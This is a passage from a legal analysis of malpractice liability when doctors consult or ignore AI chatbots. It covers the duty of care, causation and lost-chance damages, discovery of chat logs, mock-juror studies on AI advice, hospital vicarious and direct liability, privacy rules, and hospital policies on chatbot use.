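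On OpenAI's test, the best current models write better answers to difficult clinical questions than doctors do. None of these results measures whether patients came to less harm, and the test scores do not separate questions about drug interactions from other questions.

### Why better average performance may not create a duty

Berz, an Oxford legal scholar, argues that a doctor does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to defer to a system that is more accurate on average. One reason is that doctors cannot judge how likely such a system is to be wrong. A doctor who prescribes a drug can rely on trials that met clear standards, but Berz considers the standards for AI much less developed.

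A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question, and it may do worse for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. Berz would therefore require patients to prove that the system's superiority was decisive in their own case and for their own doctor, which she thinks they could seldom do.

In her view, doctors should have a duty to use an AI system only if a regulator has approved it, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who then does not use it should have to explain why. Acceptable reasons could include that the patient refused or differs from those the system was designed for, but "mere unease" is not enough.

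Berz limits her argument to AI that analyses data, such as scans, and explicitly excludes generative models. Her conditions would be even harder for a general-purpose chatbot to meet, because the consumer version has no regulator authorisation and its developer reveals little about its training. The approval condition would also need adjusting in the United States, where a clinician edition may be exempt from device regulation and so never need approval.

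Her argument is weaker when the doctor has no independent reason to disagree with the chatbot. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and blood results into a chatbot, and it suggests a rare adrenal disorder the doctor had not thought of. A simple blood test would help confirm it or rule it out, and nothing in the examination or history counts against it. The doctor ignores the suggestion, and the patient later collapses from that disorder.

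This doctor never thought of the disorder, so can hardly claim to be better than average at spotting it. In any case, English law judges doctors by an objective standard, as Berz herself explains. Whether the system would have outperformed this doctor bears more on causation than on carelessness. The doctor may not know how often the chatbot is wrong, but can order a blood test without knowing that.

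Simple arithmetic also gives a reason to take the suggestion seriously. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 85 per cent, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, with the AI right in 14.25 per cent (0.95 × 0.15) and the doctor right in 4.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.85). The AI is therefore right in about 77 per cent of disagreements. A doctor has good reason to think that this average does not apply if they have noticed something the AI was not told, but not otherwise.

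Berz might accept much of this for an endorsed system, since she would expect a doctor to engage with its advice and explain any departure from it. For other systems, she would leave the decision to the doctor, provided the doctor makes it reasonably. But ignoring a plausible warning for no reason is unreasonable, whether or not NICE has endorsed the source. A careful doctor would have considered the same disorder even if a stranger had suggested it. Endorsement is a good test of whether a doctor must consult a system, but it matters less once the doctor has read a specific warning that is easy to check.

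### Consulting is different from obeying

A duty to consult requires the doctor to get the chatbot's answer and consider it, while a duty to obey would require the doctor to act on it. The tugboat and glaucoma cases support only a duty to consult. Hand faulted the tugs because they could not receive the forecast, but a captain who had heard it would still have had to decide whether to seek shelter. The eye doctors should have measured the pressure, but they would then have had to interpret the result. The radiologist the taskforce describes is likewise at fault for not using a system, rather than for using it and disagreeing with its answer.

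A duty to obey the chatbot would be much harder to justify. It would make doctors responsible for decisions that someone else's software had effectively made, and would remove the independent review meant to catch the software's errors. Berz would require a doctor to follow a recommendation only if the doctor could understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. Even then, she would let the doctor depart from it for good reason.

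A doctor should check a chatbot's warning, because ignoring it could injure the patient and checking usually takes little time. The doctor should also check a reassuring answer if an error would be serious, as the original Paxlovid case shows. Either way, the doctor doesn't have to follow the chatbot's recommendation. But false warnings also take time to check, so the argument for a duty to consult a tool is weaker if it raises many of them, even if it misses very little.

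### What a patient would have to show

No court decision described here has held a doctor negligent for failing to consult a general-purpose chatbot. To succeed with such a claim, a patient would probably need evidence on five points:

1. The doctor could have used the tool lawfully and without breaking the employer's rules or patient confidentiality.
2. The version available on the day made clinicians more accurate at this task than the methods they already used.
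3. Competent doctors would have consulted it, or had no logical reason not to.
4. The time, cost and risk of false alarms were small compared with the harm it could prevent.
5. Consulting it would have changed what happened to this patient.

A chatbot may be far better than a doctor's memory and still add nothing to a drug database, so a patient who claims the doctor should have consulted one needs a study that compares it with the database. The Washington State Legislature (1983) amended its malpractice statute to refer to the care expected of a prudent provider "at that time". This is also the general rule, so a model released after the prescription cannot show that the doctor was careless.

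Evidence on the third point could come from a specialist society's guideline, a NICE recommendation or an expert who can describe how doctors use the tool. In a state that defines the standard of care strictly by custom, the patient would have to show that doctors ordinarily consult it. A state that applies a reasonable-care standard leaves more room for a claim brought before consulting the tool is common practice. An employer's instruction to use the tool would help the patient, and a ban would probably defeat the claim against the doctor.

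### The doctor who checked nothing

The patient whose doctor prescribed Paxlovid from memory has a strong claim, but it does not depend on AI. A careful prescriber would have recognised the interaction or looked it up, and the drug label and any good database list it. The doctor was careless not to check at all. The patient's lawyer could mention that even a free chatbot would have given the warning, to show how easy a check would have been.

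Centring that claim on the chatbot would be a mistake. The defence could then cite the chatbot's known errors, its lack of regulatory authorisation and the developer's own disclaimer. The lawyer would also have to prove what the chatbot would have answered on the day, which Clyde & Co expect to be difficult. The lawyer can avoid these problems by having an expert on prescribing testify that the doctor should have looked up the two drugs.

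If the doctor had checked a reputable database that wrongly listed no interaction, and a current chatbot would have caught it, the claim would depend on a duty to consult AI. On the evidence available in late 2026, the patient would probably lose that argument. Few experts could honestly say that competent doctors also check with a chatbot whenever a database lists no interaction, and relying on an established database is logical.

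A hospital could change that answer by making the tool part of ordinary care. Suppose it had connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to its patient charts, tested it on drug interactions, and told doctors to run every new prescription through it. A doctor who skipped that step would have to explain why, much as if they had skipped the database. If the model had warned about the verapamil, the doctor would have had to address the warning before prescribing, but would not have had to accept any alternative the model proposed.

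## Prove causation and anticipate how jurors judge AI use

A patient who proves that a doctor used a chatbot carelessly can still lose on causation if the patient cannshow that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, an English case from the late 1960s, a night watchman came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The casualty doctor sent him away without examining him, and he died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The doctor had been negligent, but the watchman's widow lost because her husband would probably have died even with prompt treatment.

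### What a proper check would have changed

The Paxlovid patient is in a much stronger position. The court would compare what happened with what would have happened after a proper check, such as reading the drug label, so the patient does not have to explain why the chatbot got the answer wrong. Most of the evidence would be medical, including blood pressure readings from before the prescription, the time between the first dose and the collapse, and whether the patient recovered once the hospital stopped the drugs. If another antiviral and a lower dose of verapamil would each probably have kept the patient out of hospital, it does not matter which a careful doctor would have chosen.

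The doctor might testify that they would have prescribed Paxlovid even after reading the label's warning. Under *Bolitho*, that testimony would help only if prescribing it despite the warning would have been reasonable. The family in *Bolitho* would have won if not inserting a breathing tube would itself have been negligent, whatever the doctor said she would have done.

The doctor also cannot easily argue that the chatbot's mistake, rather than their own, caused the injury, because the purpose of checking an answer is to catch such mistakes. Mandagere writes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain of causation.

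Whittaker reports that the taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying English law's ordinary "but for" test to AI. Courts relax the test in a few situations. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers who had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs could not prove whose dust had caused their cancer. The House of Lords let them succeed by showing that an employer's negligence had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to treat causation differently too. Clyde & Co also quote its view that a defendant could be liable for making a material contribution to harm involving AI. A patient suing a doctor should not count on either exception, because judges have kept *Fairchild* narrow and a failure to look up two drugs seldom leaves scientific uncertainty about what caused the harm.

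### Who can get the chat log

The Paxlovid patient could win without seeing the doctor's conversation with the chatbot, since the prescription and the list of current medicines are enough to show the mistake. The conversation matters more to the argument over how careful the doctor was, because it would show whether the doctor mentioned verapamil, what the chatbot answered, and how long the doctor took to act on the answer. It might help the defence, and a claim against the developer would be hard to bring without it.

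The account holder is the easiest source of the chat history. In US federal courts, and in most state courts under similar rules, each side must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A doctor controls the chat history in their personal account. If the patient has sued only the hospital, the patient's lawyer can subpoena the doctor. Because the medical notes may not mention a chatbot, the lawyer should ask every prescriber under oath whether they consulted one. An export of the account's data is better evidence than a screenshot, which may leave out dates and earlier messages.

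Getting the log from the developer is harder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops email and messaging companies from giving the contents of customers' messages to private litigants without consent. Lawyers can argue over whether the Act covers a chatbot company, but a court can avoid the question by ordering the doctor to download the conversation. A hospital that bought the chatbot can normally retrieve staff conversations itself. If the doctor used a personal account, the hospital may have only a record that a phone connected to the chatbot's website, or no record at all if the phone was using mobile data.

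In England the patient normally sues the NHS trust, which may not control an employee's private account. The patient may therefore need a court order requiring the doctor personally to disclose documents, which the court can make even if the doctor is not a party to the case.

Doctors can also delete conversations. OpenAI has usually removed deleted consumer chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing copyright claims against the company, made it keep chats that users had deleted, but that obligation ended that September. A lawyer who suspects that a doctor used a chatbot should therefore immediately ask the doctor, the hospital and the developer in writing to preserve the records.

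A doctor who deletes chatbot history after learning of a claim risks serious penalties. Under the federal rules, if a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable. If the loss was careless, the judge can order only milder measures, and normally orders none if the evidence was deleted before anyone expected a claim. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, where the penalties vary.

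English judges can view a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's breach of duty created a gap in the evidence. The authority is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which a shipping company had failed to measure the noise on its ships. Mandagere reports the taskforce's suggestion that courts might do the same when a professional should have recorded a decision about the reliability of an AI output but did not. A doctor who leaves the chatbot out of the notes could then have no record of checking its output and also face a judge who gives the patient the benefit of the doubt.

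### Asking the chatbot again

If the conversation is gone, an expert may try to recreate it, and the taskforce expects experts' experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence. But chatbots usually generate answers partly at random, so the same question can produce a warning on one attempt and reassurance on the next. The developer may also have withdrawn the model the doctor used. Even if programmers can still access it, the consumer app may have added instructions, search results or details from the doctor's earlier chats.

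The value of a repeat test as evidence depends on the claim. Suppose an expert puts the Paxlovid question to the original model 100 times, and it misses the interaction 20 times. That makes the doctor's account of a wrong answer believable, but does not establish what the doctor saw. If the patient instead claims that the doctor should have consulted the chatbot, the court needs to know whether the chatbot would probably have warned of the interaction, and 80 warnings in 100 attempts is good evidence that it would. Six warnings in ten attempts would be poor evidence, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent.

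The patient would still have to show that a warning would have changed the doctor's decision. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right answer 64.3 per cent of the time. If a model warns in 80 per cent of attempts and doctors accept 64.3 per cent of its warnings, consulting it leads to the right decision about 51 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.643), which barely satisfies the balance of probabilities. When doctors thought a cited source supported a right answer, they accepted it 77 per cent of the time, which would raise the result to 62 per cent. Otherwise they accepted it 34 per cent of the time, which would lower the result to 27 per cent. A patient might therefore succeed if the doctor had access to a clinician edition with good citations, and fail if the only available tool gave none.

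These percentages describe what doctors did in an experiment on skin conditions. Under *Bolitho*, they matter less in court if the warning was so clear that ignoring it would have been negligent.

A patient's lawyer may also want to show jurors a chatbot's answer as proof of what the doctor should have known. David Simon, a law professor quoted in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), thinks a court would admit it for that purpose only if AI had become the standard of care. An expert witness can instead testify about what the doctor should have known and answer questions about it.

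### A lost chance of survival

Suppose a doctor describes a patient's lump to a chatbot, accepts its answer that the lump is harmless, and does not refer the patient to a specialist. The lump is cancer, and by the time another doctor diagnoses it, the patient's chance of survival has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. The patient later dies. Full damages for the death would be $1 million.

Of 100 such patients, 40 would survive with prompt treatment and 60 would die anyway. The family cannot show that this patient was probably one of the 40, so under the ordinary test they receive nothing, even if the doctor admits carelessness.

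Many US states avoid that result by treating the lost chance as an injury in itself. Massachusetts, whose highest court adopted this approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), multiplies the full damages by the fall in the chance of survival:

(0.40 − 0.25) × $1,000,000 = $150,000

The family could argue that $150,000 is too low. With the delay, 75 of the 100 patients die instead of 60, so the delay accounts for 15 of the 75 deaths. A family whose relative has died could ask for a fifth of the damages, or $200,000. Paying $150,000 to all 100 patients costs the same as paying $200,000 to the 75 families, and both totals equal full damages for the 15 additional deaths. The Massachusetts formula therefore compensates in full only if surviving patients can also claim.

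Some other states relax the causation test instead. Jurors there can find that the delay was a substantial factor in the death, and in some of those states they can then award the full $1 million. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim on almost the same figures, after a late diagnosis of lung cancer cut the chance of five-year survival from 39 to 25 per cent. Texas and Florida keep the ordinary test, so the family would get nothing there.

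English courts have also refused to compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Dr Scott had negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his left arm was harmless, which delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42 to 25 per cent. The trial judge accepted that Gregg had lost this chance, as CMS recounts, but dismissed the claim because of *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), in which a boy who had lost a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent damage to his hip recovered nothing for that loss. Gregg lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two.

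Lord Nicholls, who dissented, pointed out that a patient who loses a 45 per cent chance of recovery gets nothing, while one who loses a 55 per cent chance can get damages. He thought this left the doctor's duty to the sicker patient "hollow". English courts already award damages for some lost chances. For example, a client whose solicitor misses a deadline for suing can recover the value of the lost claim without proving that it would probably have succeeded. Lord Nicholls accepted that survival statistics cannot show which group a particular patient would have been in, but thought they were good enough for valuing a chance.

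His argument about fairness is hard to answer. The majority worried mainly about the size of the change, because compensating patients for possible rather than probable harm would affect claims far beyond cancer, and they thought Parliament should make such a reform. An English lawyer with the lump case would therefore look for harm that the delay probably caused, such as extra pain, harsher treatment or a shorter life.

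### Mock jurors and the hospital's AI

Most American malpractice trials have juries, and lawyers settle other claims partly based on what they expect a jury would do. They have little guidance from actual verdicts on AI use. In October 2025 an executive of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that no documented US malpractice case had centred on AI. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

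The first of these experiments is *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer. In March 2020 they gave US adults a case adapted from Price, Gerke and Cohen, whose framework predicts liability when non-standard care harms the patient. In the case, a hospital's AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose is either standard (900 mg every three weeks) or five times higher, and the doctor either accepts it or gives the other dose. Each participant read one of the four versions, all of which ended in harm to the patient, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analysed responses from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished, having excluded most of the rest for failing comprehension checks.

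Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They asked the physicians to imagine being the medical expert in the case, because German courts rely heavily on such experts.

| AI recommended | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
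|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest average rating, which is consistent with the framework because this doctor gave non-standard care. But the framework predicts that a doctor who follows non-standard advice will be rated lower than one who rejects it, and participants rated those two doctors about equally. In 2020 they slightly preferred the one who followed the AI. Tobia and colleagues conclude that jurors give a doctor credit both for standard care and for following the AI.

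The benefit of accepting standard advice rather than rejecting it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 in the later American sample. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, but while the overall pattern held, the effect was much smaller. The two surveys used different samples and slightly different questions, so the drop does not prove that Americans' opinion of AI changed.

To support the claim that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice come out the same, Tacconelli and colleagues ran equivalence tests. These ask whether a difference falls inside limits that the researchers chose in advance. All three groups passed:

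| Group | Accepting minus rejecting non-standard advice | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
| German adults | −0.14 | −0.35 to 0.06 |
| German physicians | 0.28 | −0.12 to 0.67 |

The article misprints the physicians' highest mean as 60.07 instead of 6.07, and its main text mistakenly repeats the American confidence interval for the physicians. The table uses the interval from the abstract, which fits the means.

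The equivalence test's limits were wide, at half a standard deviation in either direction, or about 0.8 points for the lay groups. German adults rated accepting standard advice 0.51 points higher than rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues count that difference as a real effect, yet it would pass the same test. "Equivalent" therefore means only that there was no large difference.

The German physicians were more lenient than either lay group, and they rated following the AI equally highly whether or not its advice was standard. Tacconelli and colleagues think the physicians too gave credit for both standard care and following the AI. A simple preference for following the AI would explain the physicians' ratings about as well, because neither the type of advice nor its interaction with the doctor's decision had a significant effect. The physician sample was smaller than planned and came from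 four university hospitals.

The design also makes it hard to tell whether participants were influenced by respect for AI or by hindsight. Because the patient always came to harm, the AI was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Some participants may have judged the doctor who rejected its advice more harshly only because the AI turned out to be right.

### Radiologists who overrule a correct AI

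In a June 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues examined radiologists' disagreement with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how they gave more than 1,300 adults two invented lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after the delay. The researchers randomly varied whether the story mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

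In the brain case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding. When the AI had also missed it, half sided with the patient, and only a third did if they also knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI is perfect, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

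The same group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, in which 282 participants considered the same kind of missed bleed, on a scan the AI had correctly flagged. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other both before and after. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after two. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes this as "almost 50% more likely", but 74.7 per cent is only 41 per cent higher than 52.9 per cent.

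The extra reading made the radiologist look more careful, perhaps by showing that they had formed their own opinion, but it did not help the patient, because the radiologist was wrong both times. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem.

### How clinicians judge a colleague who uses generative AI

Expert witnesses are clinicians, and they may judge a doctor more harshly for relying on a chatbot. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to assess a fictional doctor choosing a drug for a patient with diabetes. They rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 if the doctor used no generative AI, 4.99 if the doctor used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 if it was the main decision-making tool. The clinicians still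 considered generative AI useful for making accurate assessments, and preferred versions customised for their institution.

Yang and colleagues measured professional reputation, not breach of the standard of care, and they surveyed volunteers from one health system in August and September 2024. But their survey is closer to the Paxlovid case than the chemotherapy experiments are, because it concerns generative AI and a doctor's choice of drug. It also gives the patient's lawyer reason to expect to find an expert who thinks poorly of the Paxlovid doctor's method, though that expert would still have to explain what was wrong with the prescription.

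Hospitals may face a similar reaction. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people held a hospital more responsible, and said they were more likely to sue, when an injury involved AI than when it involved a doctor alone. The reaction was weaker when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI.

### From a hospital system to a personal account

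No experiment described here asked jurors to judge a doctor who had consulted a general-purpose chatbot on a personal account. Tobia and colleagues told participants that the AI had all the relevant regulatory approvals, and in both chemotherapy experiments the hospital used it routinely. A doctor who follows a tool chosen by an employer can appear to be doing the job properly. A juror may see the use of a private ChatGPT account very differently, especially if the hospital had banned it. Simon expects the public to be sceptical of machine-made diagnoses and treatment plans, and the chemotherapy experiments do not rule out such scepticism towards consumer products.

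Participants in these studies also read a short summary alone, without hearing opposing experts, deliberating with other jurors or setting damages. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a real defendant might dispute. An average rating is also not a verdict. In the 2023 and 2024 samples, every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful colleague could have made even the lowest-rated doctor's decision. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury, so the lay results have little direct use there.

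The scenario closest to the Paxlovid case is the one in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed. The AI's agreement helped that radiologist only a little, cutting the share who sided with the patient from 56 to 50 per cent. Evidence of a low error rate might help the Paxlovid doctor more, though the patient's lawyer could respond with the older study that found most of ChatGPT's drug answers unsatisfactory. Jurors can also read a drug label that warns about verapamil, which they could not do with a brain scan. A lawyer could test the label's effect on a mock jury with two versions of the case, one in which the doctor asked a chatbot and one in which the doctor checked nothing.

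## Decide what the hospital owes and write its policy

A patient injured by a prescription will usually want to claim against the doctor's employer, which can pay more than most individuals. Suppose the Paxlovid doctor worked in a hospital's outpatient clinic. The hospital could be liable for the doctor's carelessness even if its managers did nothing wrong. It could also be liable for its own failings, such as leaving staff without a reliable way to check drug interactions.

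### Liability for an employee's mistake

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work. The patient has to prove only that the doctor was negligent and was doing the hospital's work at the time. The hospital is then liable even if it hired carefully and no manager knew about the chatbot. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that an organisation cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool has no legal personality, but can be liable for an employee who uses the tool negligently.

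Courts usually treat a doctor who uses a forbidden chatbot on a personal phone as acting within the job, because they distinguish between the work an employer assigns and the way an employee does it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus despite written instructions not to, and the company still had to pay for the damage. American courts also treat a forbidden method as part of the job if the employee was doing the employer's work. The hospital employs the Paxlovid doctor to prescribe, so a ban on ChatGPT would not defeat the patient's claim.

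### When the doctor is an independent contractor

Many doctors in US hospitals are not employees. They belong to separate medical groups, and the hospital grants them "privileges", or permission to practise there. A hospital is not normally vicariously liable for these independent contractors. The main exception is apparent agency, which applies if the hospital presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted this argument for emergency room care in *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993). The Alaska Supreme Court went further in *Jackson v. Power* (1987), holding that a hospital cannot delegate its duty to provide careful emergency room doctors.

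If the Paxlovid doctor was a contractor, the patient's lawyer should collect the clinic's signs, website, name badges and consent forms. A form that clearly told the patient the doctor was independent would help the hospital in most states.

English courts often hold the institution liable on another basis, a non-delegable duty to the patient. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for a self-employed doctor who had examined its job applicants. But in *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed its NHS patients a non-delegable duty, which made him liable for negligent treatment by self-employed dentists.

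### The hospital's own negligence

American patients can also sue a hospital for its own carelessness, a claim that goes back to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (Illinois Supreme Court, 1965). A college football player broke his leg, and the doctor on emergency call put it in a plaster cast. Over the next few days his toes became swollen, dark and cold, and surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The first hospital argued that only doctors practise medicine, so it had no duty beyond choosing them carefully. The court upheld the verdict against the hospital because the jury could have found that it had too few trained nurses checking the leg or that it should have required a second doctor's opinion.

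In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to patients. The hospital must maintain safe facilities and equipment, select competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem. Not every state recognises this kind of claim, but the four duties are a useful guide to what a patient might allege about AI.

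If the hospital had bought the chatbot, the patient would ask what tests the hospital had seen before letting staff use it, what training the hospital gave them, and whether it responded to reports of errors. If the doctor used a private account, the dispute would be about what managers should have known. Surveys showed that hospital staff used unapproved tools, and 24x7's *Health systems rolling large language models* reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. A hospital would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

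To hold the hospital liable, the patient must prove that its failure to act caused the harm, as well as that it foresaw the doctor's reliance on a chatbot. If the doctor would have ignored a ban on chatbots, the lack of a ban did not cause the harm. The patient would have a stronger argument if the hospital's prescribing software had no automatic drug interaction warning, or if someone had turned it off, because a working warning would have appeared regardless of the chatbot's answer.

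This kind of claim adds little if the doctor was an employee, because the hospital is already vicariously liable for the doctor's negligence. It matters most when the doctor was a contractor and the patient cannot prove apparent agency.

### The non-delegable duty of an NHS trust

According to Clyde & Co, paragraph 36 of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement confirms that an NHS trust using AI diagnostic tools still owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care. In the taskforce's example, a trust buys a diagnostic tool with a defect that harms a patient, and the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

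According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the draft statement did not discuss these duties, but under the final version the institution is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI. Suppose the trust had supplied a well-tested interaction checker, the doctor had reasonably relied on it, and it had missed the verapamil. The doctor would not have been negligent, so the trust would not be vicariously liable, but the non-delegable duty might still give the patient a claim.

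It is unclear how far that claim extends. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a girl who suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Lord Sumption's test covers a vulnerable person who is in the defendant's care and has no control over how the defendant does its job, where a contractor negligently performs part of that job. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's summary of the test also requires negligence by the contractor. A chatbot cannot be negligent, and its developer may have taken reasonable care. The patient's lawyer should therefore look for a mistake by the developer and not rely on the chatbot's wrong answer alone.

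The taskforce's example also concerns a tool that the trust chose. When a doctor opens ChatGPT on a personal phone, the trust has not delegated anything to OpenAI. The Paxlovid patient does not need the delegation argument, because the doctor was probably careless and the trust is vicariously liable for that carelessness.

Trusts must also consider non-clinical staff. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time, and he left before anyone assessed him. Foster explains in *Whose duty of care?* that the trust as a whole must take reasonable care not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury. A receptionist who passed on a chatbot's wrong answer about chest pain could create the same kind of liability.

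### Patient privacy is a separate duty

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals and most doctors may do with identifiable health information. Before a hospital gives that information to a company that processes it on the hospital's behalf, the two must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits how the company may use the information and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. A doctor who pastes a patient's chart into a consumer chatbot has usually disclosed it without such an agreement.

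Encryption or a promise to delete the data does not make up for the lack of an agreement. Fox and Whetstine (2026), the chief executive and chief information officer of USA Health in Alabama, told staff this when they named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as unapproved platforms. USA Health also blocks uploads that look like patient information, but only from its own machines.

Clinician editions complicate the rule. OpenAI lets an eligible user of ChatGPT for Clinicians sign a business associate agreement in the account settings, but warns users not to enter patient information unless they are authorised to sign. A doctor who owns a practice can normally sign, but an employed doctor usually has no authority to sign for the hospital, even if they can click "agree".

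HIPAA doesn't cover properly de-identified information. A hospital can de-identify information by removing a listed set of identifiers, such as names, record numbers and most dates, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A question about whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil doesn't identify anyone, so the doctor in the running case may not have broken any privacy rule.

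The doctor could still have been negligent, because the injury came from the prescription and not from a disclosure. A doctor can also breach a patient's privacy without giving careless treatment, for example by pasting the whole chart into the chatbot, then checking the label and prescribing safely. Privacy breaches and negligence have different legal consequences. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, though some state laws do, and federal regulators can fine the hospital and require it to notify the patient. In the United Kingdom, a trust may have to report a data breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours, and the patient can claim compensation for misuse of personal data without proving physical injury.

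### Ban chatbots, list permitted tasks or supply one

UCI Health, a university health system in California, bans clinical use of general chatbots. Staff must not enter patient information "or other clinical queries" into ChatGPT, OpenEvidence or similar programs. That wording covers the Paxlovid question even if the question doesn't identify a patient. Doctors may instead use Dyna AI, a reference tool inside the electronic record system, for decision support. Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI* describes a similar rule at a national health service, where employees and contractors must not use unapproved tools for clinical decisions or personalised advice.

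Other organisations permit some tasks. JUCM's *Sample Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), written for urgent care clinics, lets staff draft patient education material without patient information and summarise medical literature for continuing education, provided they verify the result. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) requires approval for each use of a tool, so approval for writing notes would not cover drug advice. The policy also covers contractors, doctors who are not employees, and personal devices.

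A list of permitted tasks has to be clear about public chatbots. Under Mount Sinai's policy, an employee may use one with a supervisor's permission if no sensitive information is involved. But another clause requires the AI Review Board's approval for tools used for clinical purposes in patient care. If a supervisor had given the Paxlovid doctor permission, people could still argue over whether the doctor had broken the policy.

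A hospital can also supply a secure chatbot. The University of Rochester Medical Center provides one called Qualified Health, and its *HIPAA Highlights* (2026) requires staff to use it for any patient information. Stanford Medicine Children's Health has run an internal chatbot for more than a year, according to 24x7. Keith Morse, its chief medical informatics officer, warns that it would be "massively risky" to scatter language models through a health system without planning how staff will use them.

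| Policy | Likely effect on hidden use | Hospital's exposure | Clinician who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Moves to personal phones unless staff have a good alternative | Still liable for employees' negligence; worse off if managers ignore known breaches | Discipline, and evidence of a prior warning |
| Listed tasks | Falls for permitted tasks, may continue for others | Must choose the tasks carefully and keep the list current | Clear breach if the task is not listed; some protection if it is |
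| Secure version | Probably lowest if the tool is quick and accurate | Must test, train and monitor; also holds the chat logs | Little excuse for using a private account |

The evidence on hidden use is indirect. Staff told Wolters Kluwer that they used unauthorised tools mainly because the tools were faster or worked better, and a ban removes neither reason. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, says in AMA's *AI moving fast health systems need guardrails* that governance can prevent unapproved use by giving clinicians safe tools. This is one executive's opinion, but it fits the reasons staff gave.

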